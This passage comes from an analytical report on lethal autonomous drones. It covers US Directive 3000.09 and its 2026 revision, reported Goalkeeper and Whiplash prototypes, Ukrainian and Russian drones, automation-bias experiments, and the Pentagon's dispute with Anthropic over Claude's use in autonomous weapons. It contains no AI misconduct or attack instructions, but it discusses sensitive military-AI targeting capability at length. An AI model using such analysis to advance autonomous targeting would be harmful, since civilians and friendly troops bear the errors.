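For smaller programmes, formal development begins only after a preliminary design review, and the directive's definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments. Engineers can therefore build and fly a prototype that picks its own targets before the three officials have to consider it.

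### The revision ordered in June 2026

Trump signed a memorandum on AI and national security on 5 June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, the memorandum gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days to update the directive, so the deadline was 3 September. It is unclear whether Hegseth met it.

A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update and asked how the department would limit them if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). He told NOTUS later that month that he had not received an answer. Horowitz, who had left the Pentagon by then, was less worried about the update because he expected the military to insist on reliable weapons. But he thought Congress should put into law the human role in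 decisions to use force.

Several bills tried to put rules on autonomous weapons into law. Senators introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* on 8 June. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would turn some of the directive's testing rules into law and make the department report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. It would also forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", which would make the directive's vague standard law without clarifying it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported in July that the House version was less detailed and left more to the Pentagon, and that it was uncertain whether the new rules would pass.

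The Pentagon has started to organise for more autonomy. In October, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that an internal memo had set deadlines for establishing it. The command could still work mostly with drones whose operators choose every target, because "autonomous" has a broad range of meanings in Washington, as it does in Kyiv.

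### Has the Pentagon approved any weapon?

In 2019, the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes this finding and reports that a Pentagon official declined to comment "on individual weapons systems" when campaigners asked in January 2023. No approval, refusal or waiver appears to have become public since.

Several things could explain the silence. The department may have had no weapon that needed a review, because its drones leave the choice of target to operators or fall under the exemptions for defence. It may have reviewed some weapons and rejected them. It may also have approved one or more in secret, since it would have good military reasons not to tell an enemy which drones keep attacking after losing their link.

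The directive cannot show which of these is right, because it describes a procedure and not its results. If the Navy showed reporters a new drone with target recognition, they could not tell by looking whether it was officially semi-autonomous, still an experiment, or cleared for autonomous engagement by review or waiver. Even an approval would not show whether a crew had ever used the autonomous mode. The department could publish the number of reviews and their outcomes without naming a weapon, which would answer part of the question and reveal little secret information.

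Pressure to approve lethal autonomous weapons has grown. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) links this pressure to Replicator, a programme to field large numbers of cheap drones that could help defend Taiwan against China. Manson told Hendrix that the military wants such drones to find their own targets because it expects China to jam them. She said an attempt to put the Pentagon's own recognition software on Replicator drones went badly, partly because the drones' makers preferred their own.

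More is public about US targeting software than about US drones. The Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video and other data to help staff find targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to search drone footage for objects. According to Manson, people were once involved at six points in the process leading to a strike. With Maven, computers replaced them at three of those points and people only supervised at another, but a person still made the final decision to strike.

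That fits the official's description of a human in the loop, but it doesn't show how carefully the person checks. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that one officer described rapidly agreeing with the software: "Accept. Accept. Accept." If Maven only supports decisions and is not part of a weapon, Directive 3000.09 does not apply to it.

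### Goalkeeper and Whiplash

Manson's book contains the most specific public claims about American drones that could choose their own targets. Kraus lists an aerial drone that "selects and fires at maritime targets" and autonomous armed personal watercraft. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson calls the drone Goalkeeper and the watercraft Whiplash.

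Goalkeeper takes off from the side of a ship. According to Manson, the Office of Naval Research and others first meant it to defend the ship, then tried to turn it into a weapon that goes after enemy targets. Under the directive, a supervised version that intercepted drones attacking a crewed ship might not need a senior review, but a version that hunted enemy ships and chose among them would need approval before fielding.

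Whiplash puts weapons and autonomous software on jet skis, which the United States can build in far larger numbers than warships. Manson reports that rudimentary versions of both weapons went to Ukraine for trials, and that the CIA got Goalkeeper into the region. One jet ski washed up on the Turkish coast, and some Pentagon officials worried that it would expose the programme.

In the interview, Manson does not describe an attack in which either weapon chose its own target. Operators may have steered the prototypes or picked the targets. The trials also may not have required a senior review, because the directive covers only organisations within the Defense Department, which does not include the CIA. The department could also have treated the trials as experiments, although that would be hard to defend if the weapons attacked real Russian ships.

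It is unclear how well either weapon works. In March 2026, Manson told Bateman that Whiplash and Goalkeeper "aren't quite there" and that automatic target recognition had not been successful on such drones. In April, she told Hendrix that the book reports some fully autonomous weapons already exist. Both statements could be true if the prototypes can attack by themselves but not reliably.

Manson's account of related work supports that reading. Developers retrained Project Maven's software on many images of Chinese ships, and in video demonstrations it could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. But spray on the lens of a small boat's camera could make the software lose track of a ship. In another test, an uncrewed boat under tow accidentally switched into autonomous mode, turned, and tipped the captain of the towing boat into the water.

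People involved have told Manson that such errors would matter less at sea during a war, because civilian ships would have had time to leave the area and the software might only need to detect that something was there. As in the earlier example of the commander's box of sea, this depends on civilians having heard the warning and managed to leave.

Manson's sourcing is hard to check. Kraus writes that Manson conducted hundreds of interviews, but also that Project Maven has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years and that its budget is classified. He wonders whether she sometimes received a curated view. Manson says some earlier reporting mentioned Goalkeeper, but apparently not its offensive role. Her account of Whiplash relies at least partly on an unnamed person familiar with the project, who seems to have been enthusiastic about it and may therefore have exaggerated how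 close the weapon was to working.

The Pentagon does not appear to have publicly confirmed or denied the claims. Manson says both programmes continue but no longer use those names in public. The old names might therefore disappear from budget documents while work on the weapons continues.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over the company's refusal to let the military use its AI model Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Manson, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that language models were not ready for fully autonomous weapons and needed more testing. The company did not object to military work in general. Manson says it had sought classified work early on and that Claude helped US forces process targets faster in the war against Iran.

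According to Manson, the Pentagon replied that it does not conduct mass domestic surveillance and already has a policy on autonomous weapons. It said it could not work around Anthropic's limits. On 9 January, according to the Arms Control Association, Hegseth had ordered a new policy on which uses of their models AI vendors must accept. Trump called Anthropic "left-wing nut jobs". Manson found it hard to tell how much of the dispute was about weapons rather than party politics.

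The Pentagon and Anthropic came close to an agreement. Manson says the negotiations came down partly to the word "appropriate" in the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon could offer this phrase as its established standard. But Anthropic wanted to keep Claude out of fully autonomous weapons and had little reason to accept that standard, because the directive permits such weapons once senior officials approve them. An official who believed that the directive requires a human in the loop might have found Anthropic's objection baffling.

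The government then listed Anthropic as a supply chain risk, The Next Web reported, and the case was still in court in April. The June memorandum went further by requiring agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, Nguyen and Horowitz write for the Council on Foreign Relations. It also bars a company from withdrawing a model from military use on its own, even for safety reasons. Kraus notes that other companies, including Google, were more willing to accept the Pentagon's terms.

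The dispute is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted to keep the option of using commercial AI in autonomous weapons, but weaker evidence that it planned to use Claude in one. A government can reasonably refuse to let a supplier decide how it fights, even if it does not intend to do what the supplier forbids. Still, if officials had regarded human approval of every strike as a permanent rule, they would have given up little by signing a contract that required it.

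Anthropic's restriction was also narrower than it may sound. Manson reported that the company entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms that obey spoken commands, but was not selected. A language model in such a swarm might only turn a command like "go left" into instructions for the drones, leaving the choice of targets to a person or to separate recognition software. The recognition software on a small drone is usually a vision model built for that purpose, so the Pentagon could field a drone that picks its own targets without using Claude.

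## Why capability, rules and practice diverge

The Pentagon's rules permit weapons that choose their own targets, but the department has not said whether it has approved one. Ukraine's government reportedly forbids automating the final decision, yet a manufacturer says that a Ukrainian unit has already automated it. The US military may therefore be using less autonomy than the technology and its rules allow, while at least one Ukrainian unit may be using more than its government permits.

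The cases show four kinds of gap:

| Gap | Examples | Usual causes |
|---|---|---|
| Crews use less autonomy than the weapon offers | ALITA, and possibly the Harop | False alarms, danger to friendly troops, legal duties, better results from pilots |
| The weapon does less than people claim | Probably the Kargu-2, and some accounts of the Lancet and the modified Shahed | Makers want sales, governments want to deter, enemies want to raise the alarm |
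| Crews do more than the rules allow | The reported test near Chasiv Yar, if the ban already existed | Jamming, a shortage of pilots, quick software updates, improvisation |
| A person approves a target without assessing it | Patriot missile crews in 2003, and perhaps the officer who kept clicking "Accept" in Maven | Speed, workload, trust in the software |

One weapon can have more than one gap. ALITA might, for example, if its operators approve targets during a large raid after barely looking at them.

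### Reasons to leave the autonomous mode off

Crews often leave targeting software off, or use it only to help a pilot, because it makes too many mistakes. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (mid-2025), Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade, said that trees can confuse the software and that it can mistake puddles with a metallic sheen for vehicles. When his unit attacked a hidden vehicle in the Kharkiv region, it switched the AI on only after the first hit. He found the software most useful once a target was burning and easy to see.

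CSIS also lists inflatable tanks, fog, snow, darkness and built-up areas as difficulties for the software. People struggle with these too, and CSIS thinks that software can sometimes detect camouflaged targets that people miss. But a pilot also knows things that are not in the picture, such as what a scout reported an hour ago, and a fibre-optic cable lets the pilot use that knowledge until impact. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that such cables had proved far more effective than AI targeting, which often failed in unusual situations.

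Drones that choose targets near the front may hit their own side. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs the Ukrainian volunteer organisation Dignitas, said that AI targeting worked best 40 to 120 kilometres away, against valuable, fixed equipment such as radars and jamming stations. According to the article that quoted her, crews generally avoided it at the front line.

The law of war adds duties that recognition software cannot perform alone. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and they must not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Recognizing an object as a truck is not enough to make either judgment. A commander can make some of these judgments beforehand by choosing an area that civilians have left and a short time window. In a populated place, somebody has to check what is near the truck when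 the drone arrives.

Commanders must also consider their own liability. Devitt (2023) explains in *Meaningful Human Command* that people are morally responsible for a decision if they had the freedom, knowledge and ability to make it and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Legal responsibility also requires that a person direct the weapon's activities and be accountable for its behaviour. A careful commander could conclude that it is safer to refuse to use the weapon, either because they know the software mistakes tractors for tanks and can foresee that it might kill a farmer, or because they don't know how often it errs and so have no good basis for sending it.

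Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes that commanders make such decisions ahead of time, much as patients write down which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide. Commanders would work through likely situations without time pressure, in simulations and exercises, and then sign a directive on what the weapon may do. This seems workable for a gun that defends a ship, because the gun faces a fairly small range of situations. For a drone over a road, a useful directive would need error rates for that kind of road, weather and traffic, and manufacturers rarely publish them. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems behave predictably enough for such directives to work.

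### The arithmetic of false alarms

If targets are rare, about half of the objects that even good software flags can be false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program flags 90 percent of military vehicles and 5 percent of everything else. On a road with 10 military vehicles and 190 other objects, it would flag an average of 9 military vehicles and 9.5 other objects, so only about 49 percent of its flags would be correct.

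The same program then scans an area with 100 objects, 90 of which are military vehicles. It flags 81 of the vehicles and an average of 0.5 of the 10 other objects, so more than 99 percent of its flags are now correct.

In general:

share of correct flags = (targets × detection rate) ÷ (targets × detection rate + other objects × false alarm rate)

On the first road, finding the tenth vehicle would raise the share only from 49 to 51 percent. To reach 99 percent, the developers would have to cut the false alarm rate about a hundredfold, to one in roughly 2,100 other objects. A buyer therefore learns very little from a sales claim such as "finds 90 percent of targets" without also knowing the false alarm rate and roughly what else will be in view.

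This is also why crews can value software that they would not let attack on its own. A pilot who checks 18 or 19 flags instead of 200 objects saves a lot of time and can reject the false ones. A drone that attacks the first object it flags has about an even chance of hitting something that is not a target.

The case for autonomy is stronger where almost everything that resembles a target is one. This may be true of a strip of front line that civilians have left, waters that merchant ships avoid, or the sky over a city during a raid. But a military vehicle at the front may belong to either army. Suppose the 100 objects are 60 Russian vehicles, 30 Ukrainian vehicles and 10 other things, and a Ukrainian drone's software cannot tell the two armies apart. On average, it would flag 54 Russian vehicles, 27 Ukrainian vehicles and 0.5 other objects. About a third of its flags would be wrong, and nearly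 all of those would be on Ukrainian vehicles.

On front lines, it is therefore easy to avoid hitting civilians but hard to avoid hitting one's own troops, which fits Shipovich's account of where crews use the software. Both are easier to avoid when the target is a radar station that somebody has picked from a satellite photograph, since there may be no other object of that shape for miles.

Real error rates, unlike the invented ones, also change with the scene. A rainstorm that leaves puddles along a whole road could multiply the false alarms within an hour, and a test on a dry range would not reveal this.

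### Why claims run ahead of the weapon

Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, notes that early publicity for the Kargu-2 raised the possibility of facial recognition. Bode also finds that many makers of loitering munitions hint more subtly at autonomy by suggesting that the weapon could attack without a person, although most also promise that a person stays in or on the loop. The suggestion of autonomy could appeal to generals who worry about jamming, while the promise of human control could reassure officials who have to approve exports.

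Governments gain from exaggerating what their drones can do, because drones may deter an enemy that thinks it cannot jam them, whether or not they work. Fedorov's comparison of autonomous weapons with nuclear weapons makes sense as deterrence even if Ukraine had only a few prototypes. The enemy may also repeat the claim for its own reasons, as Ukrainian officials may have done with the modified Shahed.

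Overselling can also put soldiers off. Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the Ukrainian company Twist Robotics, told Euromaidan Press that AI-guided drones were first used on a large scale in Ukraine in March 2024, but that interest had collapsed by June. He said another company had been selling cheap do-it-yourself kits without training, and when these performed badly, units decided that the guidance did not work. Sakharchuk was blaming a competitor, so his account may be unfair to it. But the article also describes soldiers who had paid for AI upgrades, seen poor results and lost interest in paying again.

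### Why practice gets ahead of the rules

A rule that a person must approve each target depends on that person being able to see the target. If jamming cuts the video, the crew must either abandon the attack or break the rule. The crew may have to make that choice before launch, by deciding what the drone will do if it loses its link. Units can avoid this problem by using fibre-optic drones, but the cable limits where a drone can fly.

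Ukraine's rule is also unclear. In August 2026, UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reported that defence ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. It also said that Ukraine had no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons.

The shortage of soldiers tends to have the same effect. Ukrainian officials told CSIS that they had to replace people in direct combat because Russia's army is larger. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that machines were increasingly holding the front line by February 2026. CSIS found that people can learn to operate drones with autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. Units can therefore use soldiers who could never have flown a first-person-view drone by hand, but these soldiers will have had little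 practice in judging what they see on the video. A pilot also struggles to control more than about five drones at once, so a unit that gets more drones but no more pilots will have less human attention for each target.

Rules also tend to apply to a product as it was when it was approved. Ukrainian developers train small recognition models so that they can retrain and replace them quickly as the enemy changes its camouflage. The US directive calls for a new review after a substantial change to the algorithms or the targets. At the pace CSIS describes, developers could add a new type of target before anyone had reviewed the update. Nobody has publicly documented such a case in Ukraine, but the kits of 2024 show that units could install guidance software themselves and find out afterwards that it worked badly.

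There is more evidence that crews have reasons to break rules than that they have broken them. The government may have allowed both the test near Chasiv Yar and the strikes in Crimea as exceptions. Too little is public about the orders given to the Russian crews of the V2U and the Molniya to say whether they disobeyed any.

### Approving a target without assessing it

A crew can obey the rule on human approval and still leave the choice of target to the software. People who work with automated systems tend to rely on them too much, which psychologists call automation bias. An operator may accept bad advice, or miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

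Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, studied human control in air defence, where armies have automated parts of targeting since the 1960s. They catalogued the automatic functions of 28 air defence systems and examined five incidents in which such systems shot down civilian airliners or friendly aircraft. In automatic mode, several of the short-range systems need only about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it, which leaves an operator almost no time to think of a reason to refuse.

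The clearest incidents involve the Patriot, a US air defence missile system, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In two of the system's 11 engagements, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members. The software classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to the British investigation, Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and to trust the system, and the officer who made the decision was a 22-year-old lieutenant who had just finished training.

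The army had weakened the human check before the war. It was so confident in the automatic mode that it had reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews. It knew that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but it treated this as a technical fault that engineers would soon fix and did not make the weakness clear to operators. The software's definition of a hostile missile was also too broad, because it covered anti-radar missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have.

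The scarcity of enemy aircraft made this worse. Iraq's air force hardly flew in 2003, while coalition aircraft flew constantly, so almost every aircraft that a Patriot tracked was friendly. Even a low error rate could then make a large share of engagements wrong. Air defence is an easy case for autonomy only when most of the aircraft in the sky are hostile.

Bode and Watts conclude that human control over such systems has become meaningless in some situations. Their evidence supports this conclusion but cannot show how common those situations are. They selected incidents in which something had gone wrong, and the news seldom reports crews correctly overruling their software.

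One of their cases also shows the danger of trusting software too little. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending towards them. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) also write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this identification. Bode and Watts write that the system could not determine aircraft types. Their account is probably more accurate, because it is more detailed and draws on the Pentagon's investigation. On either account, the crew would have done better to trust the information from Aegis, so teaching operators to distrust software in general would not solve the problem.

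### What the experiments found

Two recent experiments measured automation bias in simulated targeting, and their results look very different. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

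When the robot disagreed with them, participants changed their answer in 58.3 percent of cases in the laboratory and 67.3 percent online, even though it had told them it could be wrong. In those rounds, their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent in the laboratory and from 65.0 to 41.3 percent online. They were somewhat more reluctant to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military targeting.

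Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

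In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9 percent. These figures seem to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, according to the paper's statistical model.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 44 to 45 percent of trials, and treats this as a sign of distrust in algorithms. The totals suggest that this figure includes people who had already answered correctly and had no reason to change their answer, so actual distrust could be much lower.

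The cadets' better results may not come from military training alone. In practice rounds they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 percent, little better than guessing. The model adjusts for this difference, but the public also took the survey three years earlier, in 2022. The cadets were also not tested while tired, under fire or approving a hundred targets in a row.

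The experiments' results probably differed mainly because Kahn's participants could check the advice and Holbrook's could not. In Kahn's easier rounds, all the features of the aircraft were at least partly visible, so a careful person could see that the AI was wrong. Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a briefly shown picture. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers another partial explanation. Of the studies it collected, nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, and the bias was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their own jobs.

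On the invented road with 9.5 false flags, suppose a pilot approves all 9 real targets and at first recognises every false flag as harmless. If the pilot then gives way to the software as often as Holbrook's online participants did, about 6.4 of the false flags become attacks, and 58 percent of attacks hit real targets, compared with 49 percent without a pilot. If the pilot gives way as rarely as the cadets did, fewer than one false flag becomes an attack, and about 92 percent of attacks hit real targets. These rates come from artificial tasks, so the exact results mean little, but they show that the number of errors a pilot removes depends heavily on how often the pilot gives way to the software.

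The cadets usually resisted wrong advice when they could check it, and an operator with a clear picture, enough time and superiors who accept a refusal could catch many errors. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, was therefore too sweeping when he told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop was "a nonsensical argument" because operators are nearly always under pressure to defer to the AI.

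Drone pilots do not always have these things. The pilot in Мартищенко's report, who may not see the target the software has marked, is closer to Holbrook's participants than to the cadets. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's recommendation. Drone software could require the pilot to name the object before it shows its own label. This would take a few seconds, and it would work only if the object were large enough on the screen to name.

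### Is the gap between capability and use closing?

Both armies have a strong motive to remove the operator, because jamming the video link, one of the main defences against piloted drones, does not stop a drone that can work without it. In 2025, Max Makarchuk, the head of AI at Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology accelerator, told Euromaidan Press that the share of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling. He said Brave1 was already working on the assumption that pilots at the front would soon have no connection to their drones, and put the cost of a simple AI targeting system at about $150 per drone. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, predicted that by 2027 decisions about attacking targets would be made partly or entirely without people.

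The V2Us without modems, the Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia and the tests in Crimea all fit that prediction. In September 2026, McAuliffe, a specialist in weapons technology, considered it plausible that hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones would be operating on a battlefield within the next few years (*Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, 2026). McAuliffe worries that the incentives to use them will push human targeting decisions aside. In November, *KI am Schlachtfeld* (Fuchs, 2026), an article on AI-guided combat drones in Ukraine, carried the headline "We are at a turning point".

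Competition could push armies to remove operators sooner. If one army gets good results without operators, an opponent that keeps them loses more equipment and lives. Wood and colleagues warn that as combat gets faster, commanders may come to see the person as a bottleneck.

The best argument that the gap will last is that operators are useful. Russia has shown little concern for civilians in its attacks on petrol stations, so legal caution probably isn't why it keeps people involved. Yet by February 2026 it had put a modem back into at least one V2U, and by July its operators could redirect Geran-2s in flight towards moving targets. Russian engineers had already built drones without a link to an operator, but they evidently still saw advantages in having one.

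The collapse of interest in AI guidance in Ukraine in the summer of 2024 shows that soldiers will drop it if it performs badly, however much they need a way around jamming. Even McAuliffe wrote in September 2026 that a battlefield dominated by fully autonomous drones had not yet arrived. Forecasts also differ widely. Kyrylo Budanov, then head of Ukraine's military intelligence, expected real combat robots within a decade, a much looser prediction than Zaluzhnyi's.

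The enemy can also make the software less accurate. In October 2026, Maksym Savanevskyi explained to LB.ua why jamming may stop working against AI-guided drones and what decoys can achieve against them. Decoys raise the share of false alarms. If an army puts 30 convincing dummies among 10 tanks and the software flags 90 percent of both, it will flag 9 tanks and 27 dummies, so three-quarters of its flags will be wrong. These errors mostly waste drones rather than kill civilians, but an army that is short of drones will want a pilot to check the flags.

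The gap between what these drones can do without a human and how they are used will probably close first where control links fail and almost everything in view is a legitimate target, as with interceptors during a raid or long-range strikes on isolated military equipment. Operators will probably stay involved for longer on roads with civilian traffic and close to friendly troops, because errors there are more frequent and do more harm. Better recognition software would change this only if it produced far fewer false alarms in bad weather and against an enemy trying to fool it.

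Armies could also keep the approval step even as it becomes less and less meaningful. Bode argues that this has already happened in air defence, where decades of routine use made it seem normal for operators to have a very limited role, though governments never openly decided that they should. Something similar could happen with drones if each pilot has to approve more targets in less time, based on a square on the screen. To notice this, outsiders would need to know how long operators look at each target and how often they refuse one, but armies publish neither figure.

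## How much each kind of evidence proves

Armies publish little about how they use these drones, so outsiders rely on brochures, wreckage, interviews and whatever else gets out. Most of this evidence helps answer only one of three questions: what the drones can do, what they are allowed to do, and how they are actually used.

These grades assume that the evidence is genuine:

| Evidence | Capability | Permission | Use |
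|---|---|---|---|
| Brochure | Weak | None | None |
| Demonstration | Strong, for the conditions shown | None | None |
| Doctrine and orders | Weak | Strong, if public and in force | Weak |
| Official denial | Weak | Fair | Weak |
| Operator's testimony | Fair | Fair | Strong, for attacks the operator took part in |
| Strike video | Weak | None | Weak, unless it shows the operator's screen |
| Radio monitoring | Weak | None | Strong on whether anyone was steering, weak on who chose the target |
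| Teardown | Fair | None | Weak |
| Software | Strong | Weak | Fair |
| Mission log | Strong | Weak | Strong |

Even an official text can mislead if it is out of date, as the 2023 US directive may be. The US government had not published a new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Washington Post* report.

UNIDIR judged that contractors' grand claims about artificial intelligence are often about as credible as malign actors' denials. That is a fair starting point, but a statement deserves more trust when it does not serve the speaker's interests. The head of Turkey's procurement agency was defending his country when he conceded that it could field a drone that attacks by itself. The Ukrainian officer who said that AI drones missed tanks in open fields had no product to sell.

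When a drone has a data link, its operators can describe what they saw on the screen and which button they pressed. Testimony is weakest for the attacks in dispute, in which there was no link and the crew can describe only the settings, because nobody saw what the drone detected.

Radio monitoring has a similar limitation, because a receiver that records no signal from a drone may have been out of range or tuned to the wrong band. The missing signal is stronger evidence that the drone had no radio link if the receiver picked up other drones that day while in the same place. It is also stronger if the signal was missing for the whole flight, because jamming or a hill could explain a signal lost at the end.

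### A Swedish drone and a human-drawn map

In January 2026, a small drone over a snowy Swedish test range detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The drone was an ALMA from the arms company BAE Systems, running software by the start-up Scaleout Systems. News outlets first reported the strike in September. Downing (2026) used the phrase "no human input and zero external comms" in the headline of *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. Amir (2026) added in the headline of *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone had relied on a map drawn by a human.

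People did more than the first headline suggests. According to Мартищенко, they defined the mission and its limits, and someone pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by with a continuous connection to the drone but never intervened. The two accounts of the communications can both be true if the drone had a safety link that its targeting software did not use.

If this account is accurate, the strike was an autonomous engagement on a test range. People drew the engagement area, the software chose the vehicle, and nobody assessed that choice before the strike. The standby pilot was on the loop. Such a strike is better evidence of capability than anything in a brochure, and it supports the view that a small, cheap computer is enough to run the software.

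The reported hit is much weaker evidence of reliability. The reports describe one hit but not how many attempts came before it. A drone that succeeds only 30 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of at least one hit in ten attempts, and a company can choose which attempt to publicise. The reports also do not mention any decoys, civilian vehicles or friendly vehicles on the range. An armoured vehicle on snow, with nothing nearby that the drone must avoid hitting, is about the easiest target it could be given.

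BAE did not mention the strike in its press release, which, according to Мартищенко, described a three-day event in Karlskoga with about 20 start-ups and technology companies. BAE may have preferred not to advertise a drone that picks its own targets, or it may have thought the strike was a minor part of the event. The public account seems to depend mainly on Scaleout, which has an interest in the result.

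Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* explains that NATO's start-up accelerator, DIANA, had selected Scaleout as one of its innovators for 2025. Calling the trial "NATO-backed" therefore does not mean that NATO has approved a weapon or that any member's soldiers may use it. Scaleout is also working with another company on ways to retrain models in the field. That would limit how long a demonstration stays informative, because a drone's software next year may differ from the version that hit the vehicle in January.

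That same month, Auterion (2026), a drone software company, announced that a single operator in Florida had commanded three "autonomous strike drones" to destroy three targets while soldiers, sailors and airmen watched. The test is good evidence that one person can direct several armed drones at once, but the announcement does not establish that software chose any of the targets. The two companies demonstrated their "autonomous" drones within weeks of each other, but they may have meant quite different things by the word.

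### The cases side by side

| Case | Capability | Permission | Autonomous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Well supported, and central to the design | Unknown for most users | Probable if the maker's claim of combat success is true, but no dated attack |
| Harop | Possible | Users reportedly keep a person in the loop | Unlikely in 2016, unclear for the decoy operation in 2020 |
| Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020 | Plausible but disputed | Turkey says a person gives the final order | Unproven, and operators probably chose the targets |
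| Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance | Well supported for the final approach, patchy for finding targets | A reported ban on automating the last step | Not in ordinary practice |
| Test near Chasiv Yar | Plausible | Unclear whether the ban existed yet | Possible, from one secondhand account |
| Tests in Crimea | Supported by a former minister | Presumably approved as a trial | Probable, but without details of any strike |
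| V2U | Fairly well supported for versions without a modem | Unknown | Likely in some attacks, but no strike log |
| Modified Shahed | Possible | Unknown | No good evidence |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Fairly well supported | Unknown | Very likely no operator at the end, less certain that software picked a tank |
| United States | Prototypes reported | Allowed after senior review | None publicly known |

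The Russian cases have the best physical evidence, because Ukraine shoots down Russian drones and publishes what it finds. But Ukraine does not have the orders of the crews that launched them, so there is almost no evidence of what those crews were permitted to do. The American case has better evidence on permission, because the United States publishes its directive, but almost no physical evidence. The only wreckage of an American prototype that anyone has collected is a jet ski found on a Turkish beach.

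The table also reflects where investigators work. The Zaporizhzhia strike killed civilians in a city that Ukraine controls, so forensic teams could reach the site the same day. If a similar drone had killed three soldiers in a trench, probably nobody would have investigated, and the strike would not be in the table. The number of well-documented cases therefore does not reliably show how often autonomous engagements happen.

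### Combining three findings

An investigator rarely has one decisive piece of evidence and has to combine several weak ones. Bayes' rule is the standard way to do this. It starts with the odds that a strike was an autonomous engagement, before any examination of the particular strike, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each finding. The ratio is how many times likelier the finding is if the attack was autonomous than if it was not:

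new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 20 strikes by a certain kind of drone is autonomous, so the odds that a given strike is autonomous start at 1 to 19. Suppose also that a capable computer is 4 times as likely in an autonomous strike as in other strikes, radio silence from a drone without an antenna is 10 times as likely, and code for selecting targets is 5 times as likely.

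| Finding | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Capable computer | 4 | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| Radio silence and no antenna | 10 | 40 to 19 | 68% |
| Target-selection code | 5 | 200 to 19 | 91% |

The computer has the lowest ratio because engineers also install one for navigation or for following a truck that an operator has marked. Staples (2026, *The AI drone that killed on its own*) quotes Kateryna Bondar calling the Nvidia chip "the best proof" that Russia is testing autonomous targeting. Finding the chip in many wrecks is reasonable evidence of such testing, but it is much weaker evidence of who chose the target in one strike.

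The result also depends heavily on the starting odds. If only 1 strike in 1,000 were autonomous, the same three findings would raise the probability to 17 percent. For a Harpy without a data link, an investigator could start well above even odds, because it normally attacks without approval. People may therefore agree on every finding but disagree about whether a strike was autonomous, simply because they assume different rates of autonomous strikes.

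### When multiplying overstates the result

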